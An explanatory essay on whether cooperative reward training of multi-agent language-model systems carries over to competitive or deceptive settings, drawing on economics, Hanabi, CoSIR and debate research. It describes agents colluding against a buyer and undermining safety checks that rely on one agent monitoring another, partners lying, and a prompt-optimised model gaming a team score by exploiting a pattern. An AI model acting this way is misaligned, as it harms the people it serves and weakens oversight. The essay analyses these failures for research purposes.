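# Whether cooperative training incentives in multi-agent AI systems transfer to adversarial settings

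## Private information, shared rewards and what transfer means

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs, called agents, that act in one environment and affect one another's results. Often each agent holds private information, which the others can learn only if it tells them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes a team in which one agent monitors network logs, another hardware sensors and a third software exceptions, so only the three together can work out why a system failed.

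Developers can train agents with a cooperative incentive, a reward that every member of a group earns when the group succeeds. This gives each agent a reason to share what it knows. Outside training, though, agents also meet rivals, liars and exploiters (players that profit from others' trust without returning it). The question of transfer is whether agents keep sharing information in those settings, and whether they should.

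### Agents and how they learn

Most of the relevant agents today run on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write, answer questions and follow instructions. An LLM becomes an agent when developers give it a goal and let it act over many steps by sending messages, calling other software and making choices. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a single owner may put several agents on one job because its parts must run at the same time, or because one agent can succeed where another fails. In other systems, the agents belong to owners who want different things.

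Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by reward. The agent acts, a scoring rule assigns a number to the result, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, contrast this with supervised learning, which trains a system by comparing its output with a known correct answer. When several agents learn at once, each usually sees only its own part of the environment. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, treat this as an essential assumption of the field, and it is why messages between agents can be useful.

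In self-play, copies of the same model play all the roles. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play to train models for group discussion. At each turn, the model writes several candidate messages from the same briefing and conversation. A program scores them all and picks one at random to continue the discussion, but the update uses all of them. Self-play works with any reward, cooperative or adversarial, but the training partner is always about as honest as the agent itself.

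### One table, three rewards

Chen and colleagues built their training task from a table of ratings, and a small table of the same kind can show what changing the reward does. Suppose two agents must find the best of four suppliers. Each supplier is rated −1 (poor), 0 (average) or +1 (good) on four attributes, and the best supplier has the highest total. Agent 1 sees the ratings for price and quality, and Agent 2 sees those for safety and delivery.

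| Supplier | Price | Quality | Safety | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

A looks best from Agent 1's half and C from Agent 2's. Only the two halves together show that B is best. Chen and colleagues measure a message's value by how much it raises the probability an ideal reasoner gives to the right option. If every table with a single best supplier is equally likely at the start, Agent 2's half alone gives B a probability of about 23 percent and C about 77 percent. An honest report from Agent 1 raises B to 100 percent. They express this gain as a drop in the right answer's surprisal (the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability), here from about 2.1 bits to zero.

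Now let both agents send one message at the same moment, after which each privately names a supplier. Write c₁ = 1 if Agent 1 names B and c₁ = 0 if it does not, and define c₂ in the same way for Agent 2. The rewards are

r₁ = c₁ + w × c₂ and r₂ = c₂ + w × c₁,

where w is the weight that each agent's reward puts on the other agent's success. Agent 1's message can change only what Agent 2 names. Telling the truth instead of keeping silent therefore changes Agent 1's own reward by exactly w, whatever Agent 2 does. Here a lie that leaves Agent 2 with the wrong supplier has the same effect as silence. In the table below, the first number in each cell is Agent 1's reward and the second is Agent 2's.

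| Reward | Both tell the truth | Only Agent 1 does | Only Agent 2 does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint (w = 1) | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Mixed-motive (w = −½) | ½, ½ | −½, 1 | 1, −½ | 0, 0 |
| Zero-sum (w = −1) | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A joint reward is a single score, based on the group's result, that every agent in the group receives. With w = 1, an agent earns a point by telling the truth and loses that point by lying, so Agent 2 has no reason to doubt what it hears. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents have a common interest only if their preferences over outcomes are identical, not merely symmetrical. Two agents that each want the same prize for themselves have symmetrical preferences but are rivals.

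A competitive reward rises for one agent as it falls for another, and it is zero-sum when the gains and losses cancel exactly. With w = −1, Agent 1 loses a point by telling the truth. Agent 2 can work this out, so it ignores Agent 1's message, and Agent 1 ignores Agent 2's for the same reason. Both agents then name the wrong supplier and score zero. They would also have scored zero if both had been honest, so the only one worse off is whoever wanted the best supplier.

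In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. When w = −½, for example, telling the truth lowers the teller's reward by half a point and raises the listener's by one point. Each agent earns more by staying silent, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both are honest (½ each) than if both stay silent (zero each). A mixed-motive game with this structure is a social dilemma, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known example. When w = 0, each agent earns only from its own answer, so honesty doesn't change the teller's reward and training on that reward doesn't favour honesty.

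Many mixed-motive games are not dilemmas of this sort. Suppose two agents must jointly choose one supplier and each earns that supplier's total rating, which is 0 for A and 2 for B. Agent 1 also gets a bonus if they choose A. If the bonus is half a point, Agent 1 still prefers B and has no reason to mislead Agent 2. If the bonus is three points, Agent 1 prefers A and gains by making B seem worse than it is.

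*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players choose between two actions and rank the four outcomes, and in the vast majority the players have some interest in common. With a third player, some pair can nearly always gain together, if only at the third player's expense. Pure common interest is also an edge case. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes it as a particularly easy one, which leaves out the harder problems of cooperation. Agents trained with a joint reward therefore learn under pure common interest, while most real interactions mix common and conflicting interests.

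### Cheap talk and hidden profiles

The messages about suppliers are what economists call cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which a better-informed sender signals to a receiver, whose action determines the welfare of both. The sender in effect reports only the range in which his information lies.

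Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that talk can be informative even when lying carries no direct penalty, but that it doesn't generally lead to efficient results. How much information it conveys depends on how far the interests diverge. The more biased an expert is, the noisier the information he can credibly pass on, according to the entry *Cheap Talk* in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*. In the supplier game with a three-point bonus, Agent 2 has reason to discount any praise of A, even on a table where A is the best, so an honest Agent 1 has trouble being believed.

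In games of verifiable disclosure, where messages can be checked, a sender can withhold facts but cannot invent them, and a listener can treat silence as a bad sign. The economist Kartik models the cases between these games and cheap talk by assuming that lying lowers the sender's payoff. The training method of Chen and colleagues is also an intermediate case, because their program compares every reported rating with what the speaker had seen or heard and penalises fabrications. A model that learns honesty under these checks may later be used where nobody can check its reports.

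Groups can also fail to share information when nobody has a motive to hide it. The usual test is the hidden-profile task, a group decision in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option and the privately held facts reveal the right one. *Consilience* (2026) traces the task to the social psychologists Stasser and Titus (1985). In an example from Li and colleagues, four agents choose between three destinations. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks worst. Each agent also knows one fact that the others do not: the river stands just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a massive fire blocks the truck. Each fact seems minor alone, but the first two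 together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, whose driveway is still open. The agents do not know that their facts differ, so none has an obvious cue to speak up or ask.

Hammond and colleagues call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal fall short of it, and conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. A joint reward removes the motive to hide information, but it does not directly teach an agent to notice what the others don't know. A single group score also does not show whose silence led four agents to the wrong town, a difficulty researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Chen and colleagues address it with message scores, which credit the particular statement that moved the team toward the right option. These scores are a cooperative incentive but not strictly a joint reward, because different messages receive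 different scores.

### Four changes that "adversarial" can mean

Trained behaviour transfers if it persists in situations that differ from training. Suppose the two agents learned on supplier tables, in self-play, with w = 1. At least four things could change after training.

The mildest form of transfer is to a new task with the same incentives. The agents now diagnose a server failure from written notes, and both still gain from a correct diagnosis. They have to recognise which facts matter without a table to organise them. Nobody opposes them, so success is evidence of skill in an unfamiliar task, not of robustness to opponents, though either may be called generalisation.

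The payoffs can also change while the task stays the same, say from w = 1 to w = −½. A deployed model usually receives no reward, so in practice its instructions and its owner's interests determine its payoffs. This makes success harder to define. If Agent 1 now negotiates for a firm that competes with Agent 2's owner and still reports everything, it has retained its trained behavior but is failing its own owner. A better agent would share information when both sides gain and otherwise withhold it, preferably without lying.

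A partner may lie to or exploit the other agent even when the official goal is still a joint one, perhaps because an attacker has tampered with the partner. Suppose Agent 2 reports its half truthfully except for supplier B, which it claims is poor on both safety and delivery. Agent 1 adds up the numbers, finds B at −1 and C at 1, and names C. Its arithmetic was correct and its own report was honest, but it had no practice in doubting a partner because joint self-play gave it little opportunity to learn. A partner can also exploit Agent 1 without lying, by collecting its ratings and sending nothing back.

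Finally, the agents may cooperate with each other against someone outside their group. Suppose supplier C secretly offers both agents a bonus, and they agree to recommend C to the buyer. They have shared information and trusted each other, as they did in training, but the buyer is worse off. This is collusion, which Hammond and colleagues describe as generally secretive cooperation at the expense of other parties. They also warn that several AI safety proposals depend on agents not cooperating, for example when one agent is meant to check another.

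Success under one of these changes is not evidence of success under another, because different rules of behaviour can earn the same reward in training. One agent might report everything to everyone, another only what serves its own payoff, and a third only to partners whose earlier statements proved true. With honest partners and w = 1, all three share everything and earn the maximum reward, and they would do so again on the server failure. When w drops to −½, the agent that follows its payoff stops sharing, but the one that reports everything does not. Against a partner with a record of lying, only the agent that checks records has a reason to withhold information. None of these rules includes concern for the buyer, so all three agents could join the scheme with supplier C.

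Researchers disagree about which training would work best in such settings. Some would reward agents jointly, because each agent then benefits from being honest and honesty may become a habit. Others would make agents compete, so that each has a reason to expose what its rivals get wrong or hide. Still others would train agents to cooperate among selfish and hostile players, so that they learn when to cooperate and with whom. They differ on four questions: how much agents' interests can conflict before they stop sharing information, what happens to learned cooperation when the payoffs change, what happens when a partner lies to an agent or exploits it, and who benefits from the cooperation.

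## The case for rewarding agents jointly

The main argument for joint reward, as the supplier game showed, is that agents benefit from being honest, so listeners can trust what they hear. Supporters can also point to a short proof that extra information never makes a team with a shared goal worse off.

### More information cannot lower the best score

Suppose each agent i privately observes xᵢ and then chooses an action, and every agent receives the same reward R, which depends on all the actions and on the true state of the world. If the agents cannot talk, each follows a rule πᵢ that picks an action from xᵢ alone. Now give every agent the whole collection x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Each agent could still use the rule

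πᵢ′(x) = πᵢ(xᵢ),

which looks at the agent's own part and ignores the rest. The actions are then the same as before in every state, and so is the average reward. A fully informed team can copy anything a less informed team can do, so its best policy scores at least as high. This also holds when the agents act partly at random, because the informed team can copy the random choices too. Usually the informed team can do better than copy, as the two agents in the supplier game do when they pool their ratings.

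The proof works only with a joint reward, because it assumes that someone can choose all the agents' rules together to raise one shared reward. Under a competitive reward, Agent 1 cannot make Agent 2 ignore what it has heard, and a better decision by Agent 2 may lower Agent 1's reward.

The result holds on average over all situations, so a true fact can still mislead in a particular one. If the best supplier has one poor rating and several good ones, a listener who hears the poor rating first will temporarily think less of that supplier. The proof also assumes that agents can send messages without penalty, and it does not show that real agents will find the best policy, which they often fail to do. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Li and colleagues that a team whose evidence is divided among its members can do worse than a single agent that holds all of it. Supporters of joint reward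 therefore have to show that training can close this gap.

### Why a team score is a poor teacher

A team score does not solve the credit-assignment problem, because it raises or lowers the probability of everything the agents did before it arrived. Four agents who each speak in five rounds produce 20 messages, and all 20 receive the same score of right or wrong. If an agent reports the decisive fact but its teammates then ruin the discussion, that agent becomes less likely to report such a fact next time. Over many discussions these errors average out, because helpful messages occur more often in successful ones. But the signal can be very faint. Suppose a team succeeds only if all four agents state their private facts, and each agent does so a quarter of the time. One agent's disclosure then changes the result only when the other three also disclose, which happens in one discussion out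 of 64 (¼ × ¼ × ¼).

Costs create a different problem. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström analysed groups whose members share the proceeds of their work while each bears the cost of their own effort. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applies the model to language agents. Write Y for the team's output, eᵢ for agent i's effort, cᵢ for the cost of that effort and αᵢ for the agent's share of the output. Extra effort is worthwhile for the team but not for the agent when

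∂Y/∂eᵢ > cᵢ′(eᵢ) but αᵢ × ∂Y/∂eᵢ < cᵢ′(eᵢ).

If four agents split the team's reward equally, a question that adds 2 points to the team's output earns the asker only half a point, which is less than the 1 point the asker loses by asking. Each agent would rather leave the asking to someone else, which economists call free riding.

A joint training reward has an advantage over a shared budget, which people must divide. A developer can credit the full team score to every agent, so αᵢ = 1 and the two conditions no longer conflict. Free riding returns if the developer splits the score, or if agents later work for owners who each pay for their own computing.

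Malenfant tested how language models respond to such a conflict. In his game, each of two agents has a case with several options, one of which is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can either answer a question of its own for 0.35 points or give up k points to look up the unsafe option in the other's case. After looking it up, the agent can post a warning. The team earns a bonus only if both agents choose the best safe option.

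In one experiment, scripted partners ensured that a lookup always led to team success. The team's bonus was 1 point in total, so a lookup benefited the agent only if its share of the bonus exceeded 0.35 + k. At k = 0.10, the agent needed more than 45 percent of the bonus, even though the lookup earned the pair more than twice as many points as it used up. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did a lookup when it would have lost 0.05 points overall, and always did one when it would have gained 0.05.

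Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 looked up in 97.9 percent of the cases where doing so left it worse off. It understood the payoffs, and its explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. Without the scripted partner, however, it looked up 55.6 percent of the time when lookups were free and 5.6 percent of the time when they cost 0.15. The models read the payoffs in their prompts and were not trained on the game, so these figures measure how they respond to stated incentives, not what they would learn from a reward.

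Another weakness of rewarding the result is that agents may achieve it without sharing anything. Malenfant used GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own prompt to raise a score, to optimise several models for the game's overall score. Team success for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while its lookups fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. In these games the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe, and the model had learned to take the next best. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success with the optimised prompts fell to 12.5 percent, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. With its original prompt, the same model scored 89.1 and 100 percent in the altered games.

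His remedy, called CREDIT, builds sets of games that the agents can't tell apart but that differ in which option is unsafe. It replays each game with and without the lookup and gives credit only if the lookup improves the score in every version. With all five models he tried, agents given the resulting prompts kept doing the lookup after the pattern changed, though the smaller open models often failed to use the warnings they received.

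This weakens the case for using a team score alone, but it doesn't refute the pooling argument. Supporters of joint reward have responded by keeping the common goal and rewarding each agent for its contribution to it.

### How CoSIR scores a message

Chen and colleagues call their method CoSIR, short for Collaboration via Surprisal-based Information Rewards. Each training task is a table that rates four options on five attributes, with the ratings spread across two to four agents. Forty-five percent of the tasks are numerical hidden profiles, in which the ratings that every agent sees favour a wrong option and the right one leads only when the agents combine all their private ratings.

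The Bayesian evaluator is a program that acts as the ideal reasoner from the supplier example. After each message, it discards the tables that contradict what the agent has seen or heard. It then calculates the probability that an option is best as the share of the remaining tables in which that option wins. There are about 3.5 billion ways to fill in the ratings, so the program works with the possible totals of each option instead of listing every table. It does not use the hidden ratings to calculate these probabilities.

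Only afterwards does the program look at which option, y*, is truly the best. It computes the team surprisal

Φ = −[log₂ P(y* | K₁) + … + log₂ P(y* | Kₙ)],

where Kᵢ stands for everything agent i has seen or heard. The value of a message is the amount by which it lowers Φ. Suppose Agent 1 alone knows that option A has a good safety rating, and hearing this would raise the probability of the right option from 1/4 to 1/2 for both Agent 2 and Agent 3. The surprisal of each listener falls from −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits to −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. That is one bit per listener and two bits for the message.

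Several adjustments turn this value into a reward. Ordinary messages fail to reach a given listener 30 percent of the time, so the program multiplies the value by 0.7. It also subtracts 0.01 for the effort of reading each statement. A statement earns a positive reward only if it is true and the speaker had seen the rating or heard it from someone else. If the program finds that the speaker made the rating up, it deducts another 0.04. For a message with one statement and two listeners, the rules give these rewards:

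| Agent 1's statement | Probability of the right option, for each listener | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True rating that it has seen | rises from 1/4 to 1/2 | +1.39 |
| True rating that both listeners already have | no change | −0.01 |
| Invented rating that happens to help | rises from 1/4 to 1/2 | −0.05 |
| Invented rating that misleads | falls from 1/2 to 1/4 | −1.45 |
| False rating passed on in good faith | any change | −0.01 |

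The fixed penalty for making things up is tiny. Most of the penalty for a harmful lie comes from the damage it does to the listeners' beliefs, which the program can calculate because it knows the right answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would need another way to measure that damage to use the same scoring on open-ended work.

A question contains no information itself, so the program scores it by the information a truthful answer could provide. If Agent 2 asks for A's safety rating before Agent 1 has mentioned it, the question earns two bits, the maximum for any question. The reward is smaller if Agent 1 may not get another turn, or if Agent 2 has already heard a report of that rating. An agent loses 0.10 for asking about something it already knows or for not answering a question when it could.

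Finally, each agent must use what it hears to privately name an option and calculate the total rating of each of the four. Its reward is the probability the evaluator assigns to the option it named plus the fraction of totals it got right. An agent can therefore earn a high reward for a wrong choice if the evidence available to it pointed that way.

These rules treat every report as true, so CoSIR trains speakers to be honest and listeners to believe them. An agent's own briefing takes precedence over what others tell it, but for any other rating the latest report counts as fact. Suppose CoSIR were scoring the supplier game with the dishonest partner, who claims that B is poor on both safety and delivery. Agent 1 would get full marks for giving B a total of −1 and naming C. If it distrusted the report and named B, which is the best supplier, its choice would earn almost nothing. A new false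 report also replaces an earlier true one, and repeating the true one does not restore it.

### Transfer to seven unfamiliar tasks

Chen and colleagues trained three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B-it, in three rounds of 60 games each, then tested the models on seven tasks in ordinary language. HiddenBench consists of hidden-profile decisions. SILO-BENCH divides the data for a calculation among the agents, and SplitQA divides the two paragraphs needed to answer a question. The others are MathChat (mathematics in dialogue), Einstein Puzzles, Collaboration Tax (more coordination problems) and BenchForm, which tests whether a model keeps to the right answer when its peers give a wrong one.

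The most informative comparison is with Outcome-RL, a version that used the same games and starting models but rewarded only the team's final result. The table gives scores in percent, and the average covers all seven tasks.

| Model and test | Before training | Outcome-RL | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, average | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, HiddenBench | 64.2 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, BenchForm | 49.8 | 51.8 | 53.1 |
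| Qwen3-4B, average | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, HiddenBench | 64.6 | 66.5 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, BenchForm | 46.2 | 41.9 | 47.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it, average | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it, HiddenBench | 33.9 | 41.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it, BenchForm | 45.1 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

Rewarding useful messages (CoSIR) raised the average by 3.5 to 4.6 points, while rewarding the result (Outcome-RL) raised it by 0.2 to 1.6, as expected from the credit-assignment argument. However, CoSIR also got more feedback from each discussion, because it scored all 16 candidate messages at every turn, while Outcome-RL learned only from the discussion that took place. The comparison shows that agents learn more slowly from a team score over 180 games. Outcome-RL might catch up with many more games.

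CoSIR improved the mean score of all three models on all seven tasks, but some of the gains are too small to be convincing. On SplitQA, for instance, Qwen3-4B gained 0.4 points, while its scores varied by about 4 to 5 points from run to run. Qwen3-8B's gain of nearly 11 points on HiddenBench is much more convincing, and that task is the most relevant to the question of private information.

The agents shared more after training. On HiddenBench, the proportion of private facts that agents disclosed rose from 68.5 to 74.3 percent for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5 to 33.9 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 9.9 to 15.3 percent for Gemma. Qwen3-8B also shared earlier, with first-message disclosure rising from 61.1 to 69.0 percent. In one case, a team had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies after a storm. Before training, two agents never mentioned that one site had lost its generator or that another was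 the only one with a full staff, and the team chose a third site, which had lost half its roof. After training, the agents shared both facts in the first round and all four chose correctly.

Sharing raw data also let teammates catch mistakes. In a SILO-BENCH task, four agents had to count how often a word appeared in their combined lists. A trained agent reported zero occurrences in its list, which contained two. Because it had also written out the list, a teammate noticed the error and the team reached the correct total of 5. The untrained team exchanged only counts and settled on 18.

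Other measurements are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, to look for failures in conversations from three of the tasks. It identified agents ignoring teammates' input in 22.8 percent of conversations after training, down from 26.3 percent, but the rate of withholding information barely changed, from 18.5 to 18.7 percent. This is compatible with the increase in disclosure, which was measured by counting particular facts rather than judging whole conversations. An agent can disclose more facts on average and still withhold an important one. More disclosure also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Before training, Qwen3-4B disclosed about a third as much as Qwen3-8B on HiddenBench and scored just as well. Part of the gap in disclosure may come from the measure, which counts a fact as disclosed only if at least 60 percent of its content words appear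 in the holder's message, and so can miss a paraphrase.

BenchForm comes closest to an adversarial setting, and the gains there were only 3.3, 1.5 and 0.6 points. TalkHier, a method that leaves the model unchanged but has each message reviewed and revised before it is sent, did better on this test with all three models. Small gains are to be expected when training never rewards a listener for doubting a report, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. In the other six tasks, nobody gains by misleading the team. The results are therefore good evidence that cooperative skills carry over to new tasks with the same incentives, which is the least demanding form of transfer.

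### Learning to discuss

An earlier method, *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025), rewards agents for improving one another's answers. All agents receive the same question, answer it alone and then discuss it over several turns. A separately trained verifier model scores each answer by estimating the probability that it is correct. The reward for an answer combines its own score with the average score of everyone's later answers. With two turns and equal weights, a first answer that scores 0.3 but leads the group to an average of 0.9 earns 0.6. An agent can therefore gain from a wrong answer that contains a useful idea.

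Park and colleagues also give a reason to train partners together. In their simple model, an agent can contribute an unfinished idea, which has an immediate value of R_col, or play safe with a conventional answer worth R_ind, which is higher. If enough ideas come together, everyone receives R_syn. Against a fixed partner that contributes with probability π, contributing pays only if

π × (R_syn − R_ind) ≥ R_ind − R_col.

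When R_syn, R_ind and R_col are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, contributing is worthwhile for an agent only if its partner contributes at least half the time. An agent that trains with a partner who contributes less often correctly learns not to contribute. When both agents learn at once, each can learn to contribute often enough to make the other's contribution worthwhile.

Park and colleagues trained a small model on language-inference problems and tested it on school mathematics. Three copies of the untrained model got worse as they talked, from 67.7 percent correct to 64.0 percent after three turns. The trained copies improved from 67.7 to 72.0 percent. Nearly half of the eight-point difference came from avoiding the untrained team's decline. Training on mathematics and testing on inference gave a smaller difference of 3.9 points. The trained models were no better than the original when they worked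 alone, so they had apparently learned something about discussion. When the researchers instead trained a model to imitate the best tenth of recorded discussions, its accuracy fell.

MAPoRL supports joint training, but it offers less evidence than CoSIR about private information, because every agent could see the whole question. Bonuses for correcting oneself and persuading others brought only modest gains. Park and colleagues warn that their method could do harm by helping other agents collaborate with malicious ones.

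### Conventions that strangers cannot follow

The best-known objection to joint reward comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They work together to build five stacks of cards, using a limited supply of hints to tell one another about colours and numbers. Because hints are scarce, players benefit from giving them extra meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes hinting "blue" to make a partner play the first card from the left. Such a convention works well between agents that learned it together but fails with other partners.

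Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested whether agents trained by a leading self-play method could cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from separate runs of the same method. One agent would hint a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner would take this as an instruction to play the second. Cooperation failed even though the agents had the same goal and did not deceive each other, so success in self-play is weak evidence of how agents will cope with hostile partners.

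Hu and colleagues explain the cause with a simpler game. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Strangers who each pick one of those nine at random match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average, so they should both choose the tenth lever and score 0.9. Self-play never teaches this, because an agent that always partners with itself has no need for a choice that a stranger could predict.

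Other-Play prevents agents from relying on secret codes by giving each one its own random relabelling of the game during training. In Hanabi, it shuffles the colours, which makes a code based on "blue" useless. Scores between separately trained agents rose from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also had to predict which cards were playable. Scores with training partners stayed near 24. With 20 human players, the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for a standard self-play agent. But Other-Play only partly solves the problem. In three-player Hanabi, according to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with partners from the same training run and 17.36 with partners from other runs.

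Conventions are not bad in themselves. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares how often played cards failed with how often they would be expected to fail if players took every hint literally. People's cards failed 26 percentage points less often than predicted. The difference was less than 2 points for agents trained to take hints literally and about 22 for the most convention-reliant agents in the study. The human players came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so newcomers can learn them. A joint reward gives agents no reason to prefer such public conventions to private ones that work equally well in training.

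Language models start with a large stock of public conventions, the meanings of words, so a reader can understand "supplier B is good on safety" without having trained with the agent that wrote it. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), mixed teams of language models playing Hanabi scored between what the weaker and stronger models each scored with copies of themselves, without the collapse seen in earlier agents. However, the best models averaged only about 15 points. The models also hadn't learned the game through long practice with copies of themselves, so the result doesn't show how such training would affect them.

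A shared language does not help agents interpret a signal that has no established meaning. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light for free, or give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. With no agreement about the light, she should show him the animal, which guarantees the pair 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code would be arbitrary, but still used the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "dog" as the natural meaning. Some smaller models chose the safe option, so lack of ability alone does not explain the mistake. All the models consistently chose the safe option when given the same written principles of coordination.

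CoSIR has some protection against private codes. A copy of Qwen3-8B that stays fixed during training helps extract the ratings from each message, and an agent earns nothing for a report that this model and its accompanying rules cannot parse. This keeps the reports in plain language, but it does not prevent habits that suit only similar partners, such as waiting for a question before sharing or expecting everyone to volunteer what they know. Chen and colleagues compare teams of trained agents with teams of untrained ones, but testing the Hanabi objection would require placing a trained agent in a team of agents it did not train with.

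## The case for making agents compete

Agents that share a reward can still leave out information, either because nobody notices the gap or because a private convention fills it. Supporters of competition would give each agent a rival that profits from pointing out such gaps. When rivals address a third party who will decide between them, each gains by telling that person what the other would rather hide. The zero-sum supplier game seems to count against this proposal because neither agent had any reason to inform the other, but those agents had only each other to talk to.

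### Five reports and two advocates

Suppose a buyer must choose between suppliers X and Y. Of five equally important inspection reports, three favour X and two favour Y, so a buyer who saw them all would choose X. Each supplier has an advocate who has read every report and can show the buyer any of them but cannot forge one. An advocate earns a point if the buyer picks its supplier. The buyer is naive and picks whichever supplier has more favourable reports among those it sees.

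| Who speaks | Reports the buyer sees | Buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only X's advocate | 3 for X | X |
| Only Y's advocate | 2 for Y | Y |
| Both advocates | 3 for X, 2 for Y | X |

When a naive buyer hears only one advocate, the choice depends on which advocate is speaking. Hearing both lets the buyer choose as well as a fully informed one.

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts established a general result of this kind in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Write T for the full set of facts, S for the facts that the advocates reveal, and d(S) for the judge's decision after seeing S. The advocates' interests are opposed, so whenever one prefers a decision, the other prefers the alternative. Suppose that d(S) differs from d(T). One of the advocates must then prefer d(T), and it can get d(T) by revealing everything. A wrong decision therefore always gives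 somebody a reason to say more, and the advocates can settle only where

d(S) = d(T).

This guarantees the right decision but not full disclosure. Y's advocate loses whatever it does, so it has no incentive to disclose its two reports.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that a single advocate can be enough to reveal the facts if the buyer is suspicious. Suppose a seller's product has a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely, and the seller can prove the quality or stay silent. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay for the average quality, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show their proof. The remaining silent sellers would then average 2, so the seller with a 3 would speak up too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and the seller with a 2 would follow. Only the seller with a 1 gains nothing from speaking, so buyers can correctly infer that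 a silent seller has the worst product. This reasoning requires buyers to know that the seller has proof and to assume the worst when it stays silent. Neither is necessary when a rival supplies the missing facts.

The result for two advocates depends on three conditions. First, the buyer must be able to verify the facts. If Y's advocate can invent two more reports, the buyer sees four for Y and three for X and chooses wrongly. Second, the advocates' interests must be opposed. If Y has bribed both, they will show only the two reports in its favour. Third, the buyer must be able to follow the evidence. A buyer that favours the longer presentation may choose Y even after seeing all five reports.

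The advocates must also know the facts that help them. Suppose X's advocate has read only one of the three reports in X's favour, and Y's advocate has read the other four. Y's advocate shows the two that favour Y and withholds the two that favour X, so Y wins by two reports to one. Two agents with a joint reward would have shown all five. Competition therefore works best when both rivals know the same things and the judge does not. It does less for a team whose knowledge is divided, as in a hidden-profile task.

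### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei turned this kind of rivalry into a training method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge picks a winner, the rewards are zero-sum, and the debaters learn by self-play. The developers don't need to know the right answer. They hope that in every Nash equilibrium (where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The disclosure proof assumes that advocates cannot forge evidence. Debate makes the weaker assumption that a lie is harder to defend than the truth against an equally able opponent.

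The early experiments with language models stayed close to the five reports. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two debaters a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers, and each debater argued for one of them. The judge could not read the story, but a program marked every quotation that matched the text, and the judge was told to trust only those. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks it questions. The table shows the percentage of the time that judges chose the right answer.

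| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Human | 60 | 78 | 88 |

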